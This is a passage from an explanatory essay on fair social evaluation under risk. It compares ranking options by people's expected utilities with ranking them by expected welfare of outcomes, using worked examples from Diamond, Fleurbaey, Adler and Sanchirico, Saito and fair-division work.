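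The theorem defends averaging first against Harsanyi's reply, but it does not show that anyone has to prefer life chances. Grant and colleagues describe an observer with the opposite preference, who thinks uncertainty makes real people suffer and would rather those people's fates were settled by the time they are born. Still, it is hard to see how the lottery of life could satisfy Ben, because he already exists and an imaginary chance of having been Ada gives him no prospect of getting the good.

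### What everyone prefers in advance

The other main argument for averaging first, which does not depend on fairness, is that it respects unanimous preferences. Combining first can overrule them, including Ada and Ben's preference for the coin over *share*.

The forum post *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* illustrates this with a medical case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. One of two patients will develop a severe impairment and the other a slight one, with equal chances for each patient. A doctor can give both patients either a treatment that works only on the severe impairment or one that works only on the slight impairment but brings a somewhat larger benefit.

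Suppose the severe impairment leaves a utility of 20 and the slight one 80, and that treating the severe one adds 10 while treating the slight one adds 12. Treating the severe impairment gives each patient an expected utility of 55, and treating the slight one gives each 56. Both patients would choose to treat the slight impairment, and averaging first gives the same result. Combining first, with the sum of logarithms, favors treating the severe impairment, because 30 × 80 = 2,400 exceeds 20 × 92 = 1,840.

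*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Ex ante prioritarianism* applies this priority to expected well-being, by adding up a concave function of each person's expectation. It is appealing because it treats trade-offs within one life differently from trade-offs between lives. A patient may accept a small chance of a bad result for a better prospect overall, and a doctor who follows this view doesn't override that choice by giving extra weight to the bad result. The extra weight applies only when one person gains at another's expense.

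In machine learning, *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* also argues for averaging first, on the grounds that the welfare function W is nonlinear. Nonlinearity explains why the two orders give different results, but a designer needs an argument from fair chances or from unanimous preference to show which order is fair.

### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defends a form of averaging first called *geometric rationality*. It takes the geometric mean of people's expected utilities, so with equal weights it ranks options by the product of those utilities. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so people's scales don't need a common unit, but they do need a meaningful zero. Combining people's utilities first, by summing their logarithms, has the same advantage.

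In Garrabrant's main example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. Moving there for the job would be much better for him than either city, and about as good for Alice as Boston. The utilities below are illustrative.

| Option or plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
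| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| California | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| California if the offer comes, otherwise Atlanta | 3.2 | 8.2 | **26.24** |
| California if the offer comes, otherwise Boston | 3 | 8.4 | 25.2 |

If California were out of the question, the couple would choose Boston. But while the offer is pending, they plan to move to Atlanta if it falls through. Bob already does very well in the likely case, so it seems fair for Alice to get her way in the unlikely one.

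The product also has some support from formal axioms. Mongin and Pivato describe a result by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who assume that individuals maximise expected utility and that the evaluator respects the ex ante Pareto principle. Epstein and Segal also make two assumptions about an evaluator who is indifferent between two options. If individuals disagree about the options, the evaluator prefers randomising between them to choosing either one. The evaluator is also indifferent between mixing them ¾ to ¼ and ¼ to ¾. Under these assumptions, the evaluator's score must be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, the product is one such function.

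### The sure-thing principle

The couple's plan conflicts with the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms Leonard Savage used to derive expected utility. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them. The couple's two plans are identical if the offer comes, so only the case without an offer should matter. If they considered that case alone, they would choose Boston, but they plan for Atlanta.

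Preferring Diamond's coin flip conflicts with the principle too. On heads, Ada gets the good whether the evaluator flips the coin or gives her the good directly. On tails, Ben gets it if the evaluator flips and Ada gets it otherwise, and the evaluator considers those results equally good. The principle therefore requires the evaluator to be indifferent between flipping the coin and giving Ada the good.

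Harsanyi argued that a social evaluator should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Amartya Sen replied that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what those standards are. The principle is plausible when an option's value in one event does not depend on what would have happened in another. Fairness seems to be an exception, because Ben's complaint about the gift to Ada is that he would have lost however the coin landed.

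### An option that is worse in every outcome

Statewise dominance is harder to give up than the sure-thing principle, and many alternatives to expected utility retain it. Averaging first can violate statewise dominance. Both possible results of the coin flip, *favour Ada* and *favour Ben*, have a lower sum of logarithms than *share*, but averaging first ranks the coin flip above *share*.

In this example the coin at least produces more utility in total. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case in which it produces less. An evaluator can give a good to Robbie for certain, or flip a coin to decide which of two other people gets it, in which case a small amount ε is lost. The gift results in (1, 0, 0), and the coin in (0, 1 − ε, 0) or (0, 0, 1 − ε). Whichever way the coin lands, one person has the good, two do not, and some of it is lost. If W adds square roots, averaging first gives the gift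 a score of 1 and the coin a score of √(2(1 − ε)), so the coin ranks higher as long as less than half of the good is lost.

The philosopher John Broome proposes keeping both dominance and the preference for fair lotteries by including the means of allocation in the description of the outcome, as Grant and colleagues note. Losing a fair draw then differs from never having had a chance. Suppose being passed over without a draw lowers Ben's utility by 0.2. In Diamond's example, giving the good to Ada then produces utilities of (1, −0.2), a total of 0.8, while the coin produces a total of 1 on heads and on tails, so even a plain sum ranks the coin higher.

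Broome's proposal keeps Diamond's verdict but no longer relies on averaging first to justify it, because an evaluator can now combine first and still choose the coin. Someone has to decide how much to subtract for unfairness, and if that amount can be set freely, the evaluator can justify almost any choice. The proposal also gives no reason to choose the coin over *share*, because *share* treats Ada and Ben equally and so loses nothing for unfairness. An evaluator who favours the coin over *share* because both Ada and Ben prefer it still has to average first and reject statewise dominance.

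### After the coin has landed

Suppose the system flips a coin between *favour Ada* and *favour Ben*, and it lands heads. If the system then scores its options again, carrying out the selected plan is worth ln 9 and a second flip is worth ln 25, so it flips again. The same comparison recurs after every flip. Even if a second flip reduces each person's utility by half a unit, it scores 2 ln 4.5 ≈ 3.01, compared with ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for carrying out the plan.

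If a second flip is impossible but *share* is still available, the system switches to *share* whether the coin landed heads or tails. Ada and Ben then get 4 each for certain, although the original plan offered each an expected 5. Reassessing after the draw therefore removes the benefit that made both of them want the system to average first.

*Dynamic inconsistency* means choosing a plan and then abandoning it though nothing unexpected has happened. Bradley and Stefánsson compare several ways of choosing over time. A myopic agent takes whatever looks best at each moment, and so is dynamically inconsistent. A sophisticated agent foresees the later switch and chooses *share* from the start, which avoids the inconsistency but gives up the coin flip. A resolute agent flips the coin and follows the plan.

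Machina defends the resolute agent by arguing that a risk someone has borne still counts after it has been resolved. The losing child had a real chance of the present, so the mother has no reason to draw again. Trautmann and Wakker (2010) extend this defence to fair procedures in general, and argue that it restores consistency without binding the chooser in advance. Garrabrant says much the same about the couple. If the offer falls through and someone invites them to pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, they decline, because they still take into account how well Bob would have done in California.

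Bradley and Stefánsson add a reason to keep to the plan, which a sophisticated agent can accept. If equal chances are valuable in themselves, the flip has already benefited both people, and abandoning its result would destroy that benefit. Suppose the evaluator flips again only when the first flip favours Ben. Ben then wins only if both flips go his way, so his chance falls to ¼ and Ada's rises to ¾. This argument doesn't rule out flipping again whatever the first result, since the chances would stay equal. But the second flip alone would then decide the outcome, and the evaluator would still have to stop at some point and accept a result.

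These replies prevent averaging first from leading to endless flipping, though the coin is still worse than *share* in every outcome. They also restrict how a designer can build the system. Kim and colleagues explain in *AETDICE* that when averaging comes first, an action's contribution depends on the expected returns of the whole policy. A designer can choose a policy once and have the system carry it out, but a system that plans again after each event has to keep a record of the chances people have already had, or it will undo its own lotteries.

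### How much the evaluator knows

Whether a procedure counts as a lottery depends on what the evaluator knows. *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* discusses a board game in which the player with the pointiest ears goes first. This rule works like a random draw for someone who has never seen the players, but it picks a particular player for someone who has.

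The same is true of Otsuka's patients. Under averaging first, the doctor should treat the slight impairment before any test. If a free test showed which patient had the severe one, the doctor should, on a fresh evaluation, treat that patient, whichever it was. The doctor can foresee this, and so has a reason to avoid the test or ignore its result. Ignorance is much harder to defend here than in a coin toss, where nobody should know the result before deciding who gets heads. The doctor could find out who is badly ill, and keeping to the earlier plan would mean passing over a patient known to be worse off.

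Someone with a high expected utility can also be very likely to end up badly off. Suppose one person has a 10% chance of a utility of 1,000 and a 90% chance of 1, while another is certain to get 50. The first person's expected utility is 100.9, so averaging first treats them as better off. Now suppose the system can either add 9 units to the first person's bad result or give 9 units to the second person. If the score is the sum of the logarithms of expected utilities, helping the first person raises it by ln(109/100.9) ≈ 0.08, and helping the second raises it by ln(59/50) ≈ 0.17. The system therefore helps the second person, although the first has a 90% chance of ending up with 1. If the first person chose the gamble, a defender of averaging first can say that they accepted the risk. The defender can't say this when the risk comes from an illness or from the system's own policy.

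## The case for combining first

Defenders of combining first argue that an evaluator should judge the distributions that can actually occur, and rank a risky option by how good those distributions are on average. When a coin decides between *favour Ada* and *favour Ben*, each of them has an expected utility of 5, but one ends up with 9 and the other with 1. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, advise policymakers to focus on "the prospects for equity, not on the equity of prospects".

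Mongin and Pivato credit other authors with this example. A system can give Ada 3 and Ben 1 for certain, or it can flip a fair coin to give one of them 4 and the other 0. The score is the sum of the square roots of Ada's and Ben's amounts.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Averaging first | Combining first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 2.73 | **2.73** |
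| Coin | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | **2.83** | 2 |

The total is always 4, so the options differ only in how they distribute it. The coin gives Ada and Ben equal expectations, but however it lands, the gap between them is 4 instead of 2. In Diamond's example, an evaluator who combines first is indifferent to the coin, but here the two orders give opposite rankings.

The result does not depend on square roots. Economists usually say a welfare function favours equality if it passes the *Pigou–Dalton* test, which requires the score to rise whenever utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one and the gap between them shrinks. Moving one unit from Ada to Ben turns (4, 0) into (3, 1), so (3, 1) must score higher. If the function also treats people symmetrically, (3, 1) must score higher than (0, 4) too.

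Averaging first can even favour a policy that always takes from the person with less. In another of Adler and Sanchirico's examples, two people have (40, 60) if a coin lands heads and (80, 20) if it lands tails, so they can expect 60 and 40. A policy changes these results to (20, 80) and (90, 10). It widens the gap in both cases but brings the expectations closer together, to 55 and 45, so anyone who averages first and favours equality has to approve of it.

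Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, gives a larger-scale case in which climate change will benefit either the high latitudes at the expense of the low ones or the reverse, and both results are much worse than no change. If nobody's expected utility falls, an evaluator who averages first considers the change harmless, even while knowing that either result will look catastrophic.

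Fleurbaey defends statewise dominance, which rules out such verdicts, by imagining an adviser who knows how events will turn out and ranks final results exactly as the evaluator does. If one option gives the better result however events turn out, the evaluator can tell that the adviser would recommend it, even without knowing what will happen, and has no reason to ignore that advice.

Adler and Sanchirico rely on the stronger sure-thing principle. They point out that someone who averages first already accepts this principle for each individual, because expected utility obeys it, and so needs a reason to reject it for the group. The usual reason is fairness, but Adler and Sanchirico, following Broome, reply that equal expectations are a poor measure of fairness. Suppose a planner can give a good to the shorter of two people, or research their family histories and give it to whoever has less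 Jewish ancestry. If the planner cannot guess what the research will show, only the second method gives both people the same expected utility, but it is no fairer than the first. The example shows that equal expectations do not guarantee fairness, though tossing a fair coin could still have some value.

### The timing effect

Combining first also leads to the same choice before and after an uncertain event. It ranks *share* highest both before the coin is flipped and after it lands. Averaging first ranks the coin flip above *share* beforehand, but ranks *share* above either result once the coin has landed, which is the timing effect that Myerson studied.

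Peter Hammond argued for combining first because it is consistent over time. According to Adler and Sanchirico, he found in 1983 that, for welfare functions in general, only this order has that consistency. Hammond used the argument to support a form of utilitarianism, but it applies equally to an evaluator who favours equality.

Adler and Sanchirico show how much utility an inconsistent planner can waste. A planner flips a coin to decide which of two people gets 100 units of utility, and can flip again as often as it likes, losing one unit each time. Its score is total utility minus half the gap between the two people. With x units left, accepting the result gives one person x and the other nothing, which scores x/2. If the planner averages first, flipping again scores x − 1, because x − 1 units remain and both people have equal expectations. Looking one flip ahead, it therefore keeps flipping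 until only 2 units remain.

Machina's resolute planner avoids this waste by keeping the result of the first flip. A planner who combines first doesn't need to be resolute, because a second flip would produce a result that is just as unequal and one unit smaller.

### Overruling what everyone prefers

The main drawback of combining first is that it can violate the ex ante Pareto principle, as Myerson noted in 1981. In Mongin and Pivato's example with square roots, both people prefer a coin flip that gives one of them 9 and the other 81 to a flip that gives one 25 and the other 64, but an evaluator who combines first chooses the second flip.

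Each person's expectation falls by only half a unit here, but the loss can be much larger. With the sum of logarithms, a coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) is as good as 3 each for certain. An evaluator who combines first would therefore replace the flip with a certain 3.1 each, although each person can expect 5 from it.

Adler and Sanchirico prove that every continuous welfare function that favours equality leads to such conflicts. They take any unequal list and make all its reorderings equally likely, so everyone's expected value is the mean. They compare this lottery with giving everyone slightly less than the mean for certain. The lottery gives everyone a higher expected value, but if the reduction is small enough, an evaluator who combines first prefers the certain option.

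They do not think this counts against combining first. Each person's preference reflects only that person's own utility, while the evaluator also considers how utility is distributed. The evaluator's choice also never turns out worse for everyone. In Mongin and Pivato's example, if the same person comes out ahead under both coins, that person gets 64 instead of 81, but the other gets 25 instead of 9.

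This reply is less convincing if the two people have thought about the gap and still vote for the first coin. Adler and Sanchirico answer that respect for a democratic vote is a value separate from welfare. This answer keeps their theory consistent, but a designer who cares about both values still has to weigh them against each other.

### Agreement that depends on ignorance

Fleurbaey gives a different reply, which he later developed with the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. He argues that a unanimous preference carries little weight if it would disappear once people knew all the facts. Suppose that heads gives Ada the lower amount under either of Mongin and Pivato's coins. If Ada and Ben knew that heads would come up, she would choose the second coin, for 25 instead of 9, and he would choose the first, for 81 instead of 64. If they knew it would be tails, each would choose the other coin, so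 they agree only because they don't know who will get the lower amount.

The evaluator doesn't know either, but doesn't need to if they are impartial. The first coin is certain to give one person 9 and the other 81, and who gets which doesn't affect the evaluation. The evaluator can therefore side with the informed preference of whoever will be worse off. Similarly, Otsuka's two patients both want the doctor to treat the slight impairment, but only because neither knows who will have the severe one.

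The argument is less persuasive when the system will flip the coin itself, because there may be no fact yet about who will lose. Fleurbaey accepts that people who believe the world is indeterministic would object to the word "ignorance". He answers that even in such a world, knowing the final result means having more information than anyone had before.

### When everyone faces the same risk

The full-information reply doesn't work when people win and lose together. Suppose Ada and Ben can either take 4 each for certain or gamble on a coin that gives them 9 each on heads and 1 each on tails. Both prefer the gamble, which has an expected value of 5 for each of them. If they knew the result in advance, they would still agree, since both would want the gamble on heads and refuse it on tails. They also end up equal whichever way the coin lands. The evaluator doesn't know the result, so there seems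 to be no reason to overrule their shared preference.

An evaluator who combines first by summing logarithms still overrules it, because the gamble scores ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and the certain option scores ln 16 ≈ 2.77. The same thing happens with only one person, where concern for inequality cannot be the reason. Adler and Sanchirico discuss this objection using the example of Robinson Crusoe alone on his island. They suggest that some people who give priority to the worse off may accept the extra caution as justified paternalism. Others can use a welfare function that adds no caution when everyone has the same utility.

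Fleurbaey designs his criterion to meet this objection. The *equally distributed equivalent* of a list of utilities is the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the list. If W ranks lists by the sum of logarithms, this level is the geometric mean. For (9, 1) it is 3, because 3 × 3 = 9 × 1. Fleurbaey's criterion, the *expected equally distributed equivalent*, computes this level in each outcome and then averages the levels over outcomes.

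| Option | Sum of logarithms, combining first | Geometric mean, combining first |
|---|---|---|
| One coin, same result for both: (9, 9) or (1, 1) | 2.20 | **5** |
| A separate coin for each person | 2.20 | 4 |
| One coin, opposite results: (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 2.20 | 3 |
| 4 each for certain | **2.77** | 4 |

In the first three rows, each person has an even chance of 9 or 1. The sum of logarithms scores these options equally because it has a separate term for each person, and each term's average depends only on that person's own odds. The average of the geometric mean also depends on whether people's risks are correlated. The geometric mean therefore ranks the shared gamble above the certain 4, as Ada and Ben do, and the opposed gamble below it.

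Fleurbaey derives the criterion from three conditions:

- The evaluator respects statewise dominance.
- If no outcome contains any inequality, the evaluator prefers the option from which everyone can expect more.
- If there is no risk, the evaluator prefers an option that is better for everyone.

The third condition ensures that every list has an equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, the evaluator can replace each outcome with its equivalent without changing the option's value. The coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9) then becomes 3 each for certain. Everyone now has the same utility within each outcome, so the second condition applies and the evaluator ranks options by expected utility. The three conditions leave open how strongly the evaluator favours equality, since both the plain average and the minimum satisfy them.

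A designer who combines first with logarithms can adopt Fleurbaey's criterion by changing one step. In each simulated run, the system averages the logarithms of people's utilities, then takes the exponential of that average before averaging over runs.

### Risks that only some people face

Ranking options by the geometric mean can still contradict unanimous preferences when people are unequal. Suppose a coin flip gives Ada and Ben either (16, 1) or (4, 4), and the alternative is a certain (9, 2). Both expect more from the coin flip, 10 against 9 for Ada and 2.5 against 2 for Ben. But the geometric mean is 4 however the coin lands and √18 ≈ 4.24 for the certain option, so the certain option ranks higher.

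A different version of Fleurbaey's criterion respects their preference. It weights people by rank, giving the worse off more weight. For two people, one such function is (3 × lower utility + higher utility)/4, which gives the coin 4.375 and the certain option 3.75. Rank-weighted functions never overrule a unanimous preference between options if neither option can change who is better off. For the four options in the table, this function happens to give the same scores as the geometric mean.

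However, rank weights can make the ranking of one person's risky options depend on people those options do not affect. Suppose one option gives Ada an even chance of utility 9 or 1, another gives her 4 for certain, and Ben's utility is fixed. If Ben has 4, the function gives the gamble 3.5 and the certain option 4. If he has 10, the scores are 6.25 and 5.5, so the gamble ranks higher. Fleurbaey considers this especially awkward when the unaffected people are past generations, since a decision about the future would then depend on how well off those generations were.

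*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) examines how to remove this dependence. Within Fleurbaey's class of criteria, the welfare function must be either utilitarian or of a special multiplicative form, which allows any degree of concern for equality only if utilities stay within certain limits. With the geometric mean, for example, Ben's fixed utility multiplies both options' scores by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is positive. But the geometric mean ranks Ada's gamble equal to a guaranteed 4, although her expected utility from it is 5 and nobody else is affected.

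Fleurbaey proves that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. Compare three options:

- *Safe* gives Ada and Ben 2 each for certain.
- *Solo* leaves Ben with 2 and gives Ada an even chance of slightly more than 4 or slightly more than 0.
- *Joint* gives both people slightly less than 3 on heads and slightly less than 1 on tails.

Only Ada's utility differs between *solo* and *safe*, and she expects more from *solo*. Both people expect less from *joint* than from *safe*. An evaluator who respects these preferences must therefore rank *solo* above *safe* and *safe* above *joint*. But on heads, *joint* gives nearly (3, 3) and *solo* about (4, 2), while on tails *joint* gives nearly (1, 1) and *solo* about (0, 2). If the utilities are close enough to these round numbers, anyone who favours equality prefers *joint* in both outcomes, and statewise dominance then requires ranking *joint* above *solo*.

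Only a weighted sum of utilities avoids the contradiction. Full information does not help either, because nobody loses when Ada wins. An evaluator who combines first and favours equality must therefore sometimes overrule people's choices about risks that affect nobody else.

### Shared disasters and scattered harms

The choice of order, and of W, affects how much a society should spend on preventing harm. Suppose 100 people each have a utility of 100, and harm would reduce a person's utility to 1. In one case, the harm is certain to strike one person at random. In the other, it has a 1% chance of striking everyone. Each person faces a 1% risk in both cases, so their expected utility is 99.01. The table shows the most utility each person should give up to remove the risk.

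| Method | One person struck for certain | 1% chance that everyone is struck |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging first, any symmetric W that favours equality | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Combining first, sum of logarithms | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Combining first, geometric mean | 4.50 | 0.99 |

An evaluator who averages first sees no inequality in either case. Both versions of combining first justify over four times as much spending to protect the one unlucky person. Adler and Sanchirico apply this reasoning to terrorism, epidemics and contaminated food, which expose many people to a small risk but badly harm only a few.

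The order can also change which kind of protection is chosen. Adler and Sanchirico compare vaccinating everyone with waiting for an outbreak and quarantining those infected. Vaccination causes everyone a little inconvenience and discomfort, while quarantine places heavy burdens on a few people. If everyone is equally exposed and quarantine gives higher expected utility, averaging first selects quarantine, but combining first may select vaccination.

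For shared disasters, the form of W matters as much as the order of combining and averaging. The sum of logarithms justifies spending as much to prevent the disaster that could strike everyone as to prevent the certain harm to one person. The geometric mean justifies spending no more than people would choose to spend on protecting themselves, so it ranks a 1% chance of harm to everyone as better than certain harm to one person in a hundred.

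Many people would reverse that ranking because they think a society should put avoiding catastrophes ahead of almost everything else. Fleurbaey suspects that they are worrying about later generations, whose existence a catastrophe might threaten. His model already includes everyone affected, including future people, so a designer who adopts his criterion has to represent the wider damage explicitly, for example by lowering survivors' utilities when a disaster leaves nobody able to help them. Fleurbaey also cites Ralph Keeney's observation that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on some individuals, which conflicts with sharing risk fairly.

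Compensation can sometimes remove the conflict between the two orders. In Adler and Sanchirico's example, two people start with 300 units each, and a policy leads to (200, 500) or (500, 200) at even odds. Each person would get 350 on average, but an evaluator who combines first may reject the policy as too unequal. If the winner can pass 150 units to the loser without waste, both end up with 350, and an evaluator using either order would approve the policy.

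Real transfers lose value through administrative costs, or because money does little for someone who is severely injured. Suppose the recipient gains only a third of each unit of utility the giver loses. Each person then has an even chance of losing a unit or gaining a third of one, so every unit transferred lowers both people's expected utility by a third of a unit. An evaluator who averages first would carry out the policy without compensation, while one who combines first may still want to compensate the loser, and may reject the policy if the transfer wastes too much.

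## Objectives that count both chances and outcomes

A designer may value the equal chances the coin gives Ada and Ben and still object that one of them will end up with 1. The simplest way to count both is to take a weighted average of the two scores:

a·W(E[u]) + (1 − a)·E[W(u)]

The weight a runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the designer averages first, and at 0 the designer combines first.

With the sum of logarithms, the coin's two scores are ln 25 and ln 9, and *share* scores ln 16, so the coin ranks above *share* when a exceeds (ln 16 − ln 9)/(ln 25 − ln 9) ≈ 0.56. Other welfare functions give different thresholds.

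| Welfare function | Coin, averaging first | Coin, combining first | *Share* | Coin wins if a exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 4.47 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Sum of logarithms | 3.22 | 2.20 | 2.77 | 0.56 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |

The geometric mean and the sum of logarithms rank riskless results the same way, but their thresholds differ. So giving chances "half the weight" has no definite meaning until the designer chooses the exact function.

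The best policy may also be a mixture of *share* and the coin. With logarithms and a = 0.56, where the two tie, the system does slightly better by sharing about half the time and flipping the coin otherwise. Moving probability from *share* to the coin raises both people's expected utilities, but each further step adds less to the averaging-first score while lowering the combining-first score by a constant amount. Three-way lotteries like this one are best when a is between about 0.54 and 0.59.

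### Inequality and uncertainty together

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler argued in 1997 that neither aggregating first nor averaging first is satisfactory alone. They wrote that inequality and uncertainty "need to be analyzed in tandem" (quoted in Hayashi and Lombardi, 2019, *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements*). Three options, scored with the rank-weighted function (3 × lower utility + higher utility)/4, show the difficulty.

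| Option | Heads (Ada, Ben) | Tails (Ada, Ben) | Averaging first | Combining first | Mixture, a = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada always wins | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One wins, one loses | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging before combining gives the last two options the same score, and combining before averaging gives the first two the same score. Any mixture with 0 < a < 1 gives all three different scores, with the shared coin highest.

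Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested mixing the *Gini index* of people's expected incomes with the expected value of the Gini index. The index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same income. Multiplying average income by one minus the index gives a welfare function, which for two people is the rank-weighted function in the table. If the sum of square roots were used instead, the last two options would have the same score in both orders, so no value of a could separate them.

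They also described a wider class of rules, called *min-of-means*. Such a rule averages all the cells in the table of people and outcomes using one or more sets of weights, then keeps the lowest average. A single set of equal weights gives the plain average. For two people in one outcome, the weights (¾, ¼) and (¼, ¾) give the rank-weighted function, because the lowest average always puts ¾ on whoever has less. The mixture also belongs to this class. For the coin between (9, 1) and (1, 9) with a = ½, it can put 5/16 on each cell containing 1 and 3/16 on each cell containing 9, which gives 4, the same score as *share*.

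Some would not rank the shared coin first. Hayashi and Lombardi point out that if 0 means death, the opposed coin guarantees a survivor, while under the shared coin there is an even chance that everyone dies. A designer who wants to rank the opposed coin first for this reason needs a different W, because the rank-weighted function does not rank it first for any value of a.

Later work supports mixing the two values but does not settle the weight. Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, show that any rule meeting a few assumptions about welfare under uncertainty must score an option strictly between its averaging-first and combining-first values, which rules out both pure orders. They also derive a rule that takes a weighted average of the lower and the higher of the two values. When W is concave and everyone agrees on the probabilities, the averaging-first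 value is the higher one by Jensen's inequality, so their rule becomes the mixture above.

*An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* applies a generalised Gini function to people's average allocations and adds a term for how their results are correlated. This measure can express a preference for both randomising among unfair allocations and "shared destiny".

### What the mixture gives up

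Suppose a designer uses logarithms and sets a = 0.6. Flipping the coin then scores the same as giving each person 4.08 for certain. If sharing gives each person 4, the system flips the coin, although both possible results have a lower welfare score than sharing. This violates statewise dominance. If sharing gives each person 4.5, the system shares, although Ada and Ben both expect more from the coin. This violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

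Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, make this criticism of combined criteria in general. They add that such criteria are usually non-separable, so people or events unaffected by a choice can still influence it. The mixture does keep the weaker guarantee that an option scoring higher under both orders of aggregation always scores higher overall.

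Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, identify two more principles that a mixture has to abandon. One is independence, which, like the sure-thing principle, requires an evaluator to ignore a result that two lotteries share. Suppose someone would take 8 and leave another person 5 rather than have 7 each. Now suppose that choice applies only if a coin lands tails, and on heads this person gets 1,000 and the other gets nothing. Many people would switch to 7 each, to compensate the other person for the risk of getting nothing. Independence rules out the switch, so an evaluator who follows it can't take fairness in chances into account.

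The second principle, *correlation invariance*, is that if Ben's two possible results are fixed, the ranking of Ada's gambles should not depend on which of his results goes with heads. Suppose an evaluator prefers Ada and Ben to win and lose together. If Ben wins on heads, the evaluator wants Ada to win on heads too. Correlation invariance then requires the evaluator to want Ada to win on heads even if Ben wins on tails, which means preferring opposite results. This contradicts the original preference if it makes no difference which side of the coin is called heads.

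Fudenberg and Levine propose the same kind of mixture and accept both losses. To evaluate a gamble for Ada, a system using this mixture with a function such as the rank-weighted one needs both her odds and how likely Ben is to win when she does.

Fleurbaey and colleagues explore a way to restore dominance by letting the value of an outcome depend on what could have happened instead. The mixture can be rewritten in this form. With a = 0.6, the result (9, 1) after a fair coin flip scores 0.6 × ln 25 + 0.4 × ln 9 ≈ 2.81, while (9, 1) without a flip scores 2.20. Either result of the flip scores higher than *share*, which scores 2.77, so choosing the coin no longer violates dominance. But the mixture can still rank the option Ada and Ben both prefer below another. Fleurbaey and colleagues find that even in this broader framework, an evaluator who wants dominance and separability must choose between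 respecting people's own preferences and giving priority to the worst off.

### Where the weight comes from

*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito, 2013) derives the mixture from axioms, starting with a person who has a stake in the result. A man finds a Super Bowl ticket and can keep it or flip a coin with his brother for it. His utility is his own payoff minus a penalty for envy if his brother has more, or for guilt if his brother has less. Suppose the penalty per unit of difference is 1 for envy and 0.6 for guilt.

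Keeping the ticket is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Flipping the coin gives the brothers equal expectations of ½, which are worth 0.5, but the outcomes are worth 0.4 if he wins and −1 if he loses, an average of −0.3. If a is the weight on chances, he flips the coin only if 0.5a − 0.3(1 − a) is at least 0.4, which requires a to be at least 0.875. The threshold is this high partly because he may lose the ticket by flipping, a risk that an impartial evaluator doesn't face.

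Two of Saito's axioms produce the weighted average. Under the first, a lottery that does at least as well as another in both orders must rank at least as high, so only the two scores matter. Saito calls this dominance, but it is weaker than statewise dominance. The second is a limited form of independence, under which the ranking of two lotteries must not change if the evaluator mixes each, in the same proportion, with an allocation that gives everyone the same amount. Such mixing moves both scores of each lottery the same fraction of the way towards that amount. The evaluator must therefore trade one score against the other at a constant rate, which gives a weighted average. Saito does not require independence when lotteries are mixed with unequal allocations, since those can change whose prospects are better.

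The result extends beyond envy and guilt to any concave function whose score changes proportionally when one blends an allocation with one that gives everyone the same amount. The minimum and the rank-weighted function qualify, but the sum of logarithms doesn't, and it violates Saito's limited independence. At a = 0.56 the coin and *share* tie, so a three-way lottery that replaces half of the coin's probability with *share* should score the same as the coin, but with logarithms it scores higher. A designer who wants support from Saito's axioms should therefore use the minimum or the rank-weighted function.

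The designer can then find the weight a by asking a panel what certain amount for each person would be as good as the coin, much as Saito proposes to measure it in experiments. With the minimum, the coin is worth 5a + 1 × (1 − a) = 1 + 4a, so if the panel considers it as good as 3 each for certain, a is ½. With the rank-weighted function, the coin is worth 3 + 2a, and the same answer gives a = 0. The designer therefore has to measure the panel's attitude to inequality in riskless cases before using its answer to determine a.

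### Lotteries with only acceptable results

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by setting one standard for chances and another for results. Computer scientists call this approach *best-of-both-worlds fairness*. Aziz, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness in Committee Voting*, trace it to work on dividing goods that can't be split. For such goods, a common pair of standards is:

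- *Envy-freeness ex ante*: nobody would expect more, by their own valuation, from another person's side of the lottery.
- *Envy-freeness up to one item ex post*: in every possible result, if someone envies another person's bundle, removing a single item from that bundle would end the envy.

The second standard is weaker than full envy-freeness because a fully envy-free division may not exist. Suppose Ada and Ben both value a laptop at 6, a camera at 3 and a radio at 2. The total is 11, and no split gives them equal value, so one of them will always envy the other. The table shows three ways to divide the items, with a fair coin deciding who gets which bundle.

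| Bundles | Values | Each person expects | Larger bundle without the laptop | Meets the ex post standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything / nothing | 11 and 0 | 5.5 | 5 | No |
| Laptop and camera / radio | 9 and 2 | 5.5 | 3 | No |
| Laptop / camera and radio | 6 and 5 | 5.5 | 0 | Yes |

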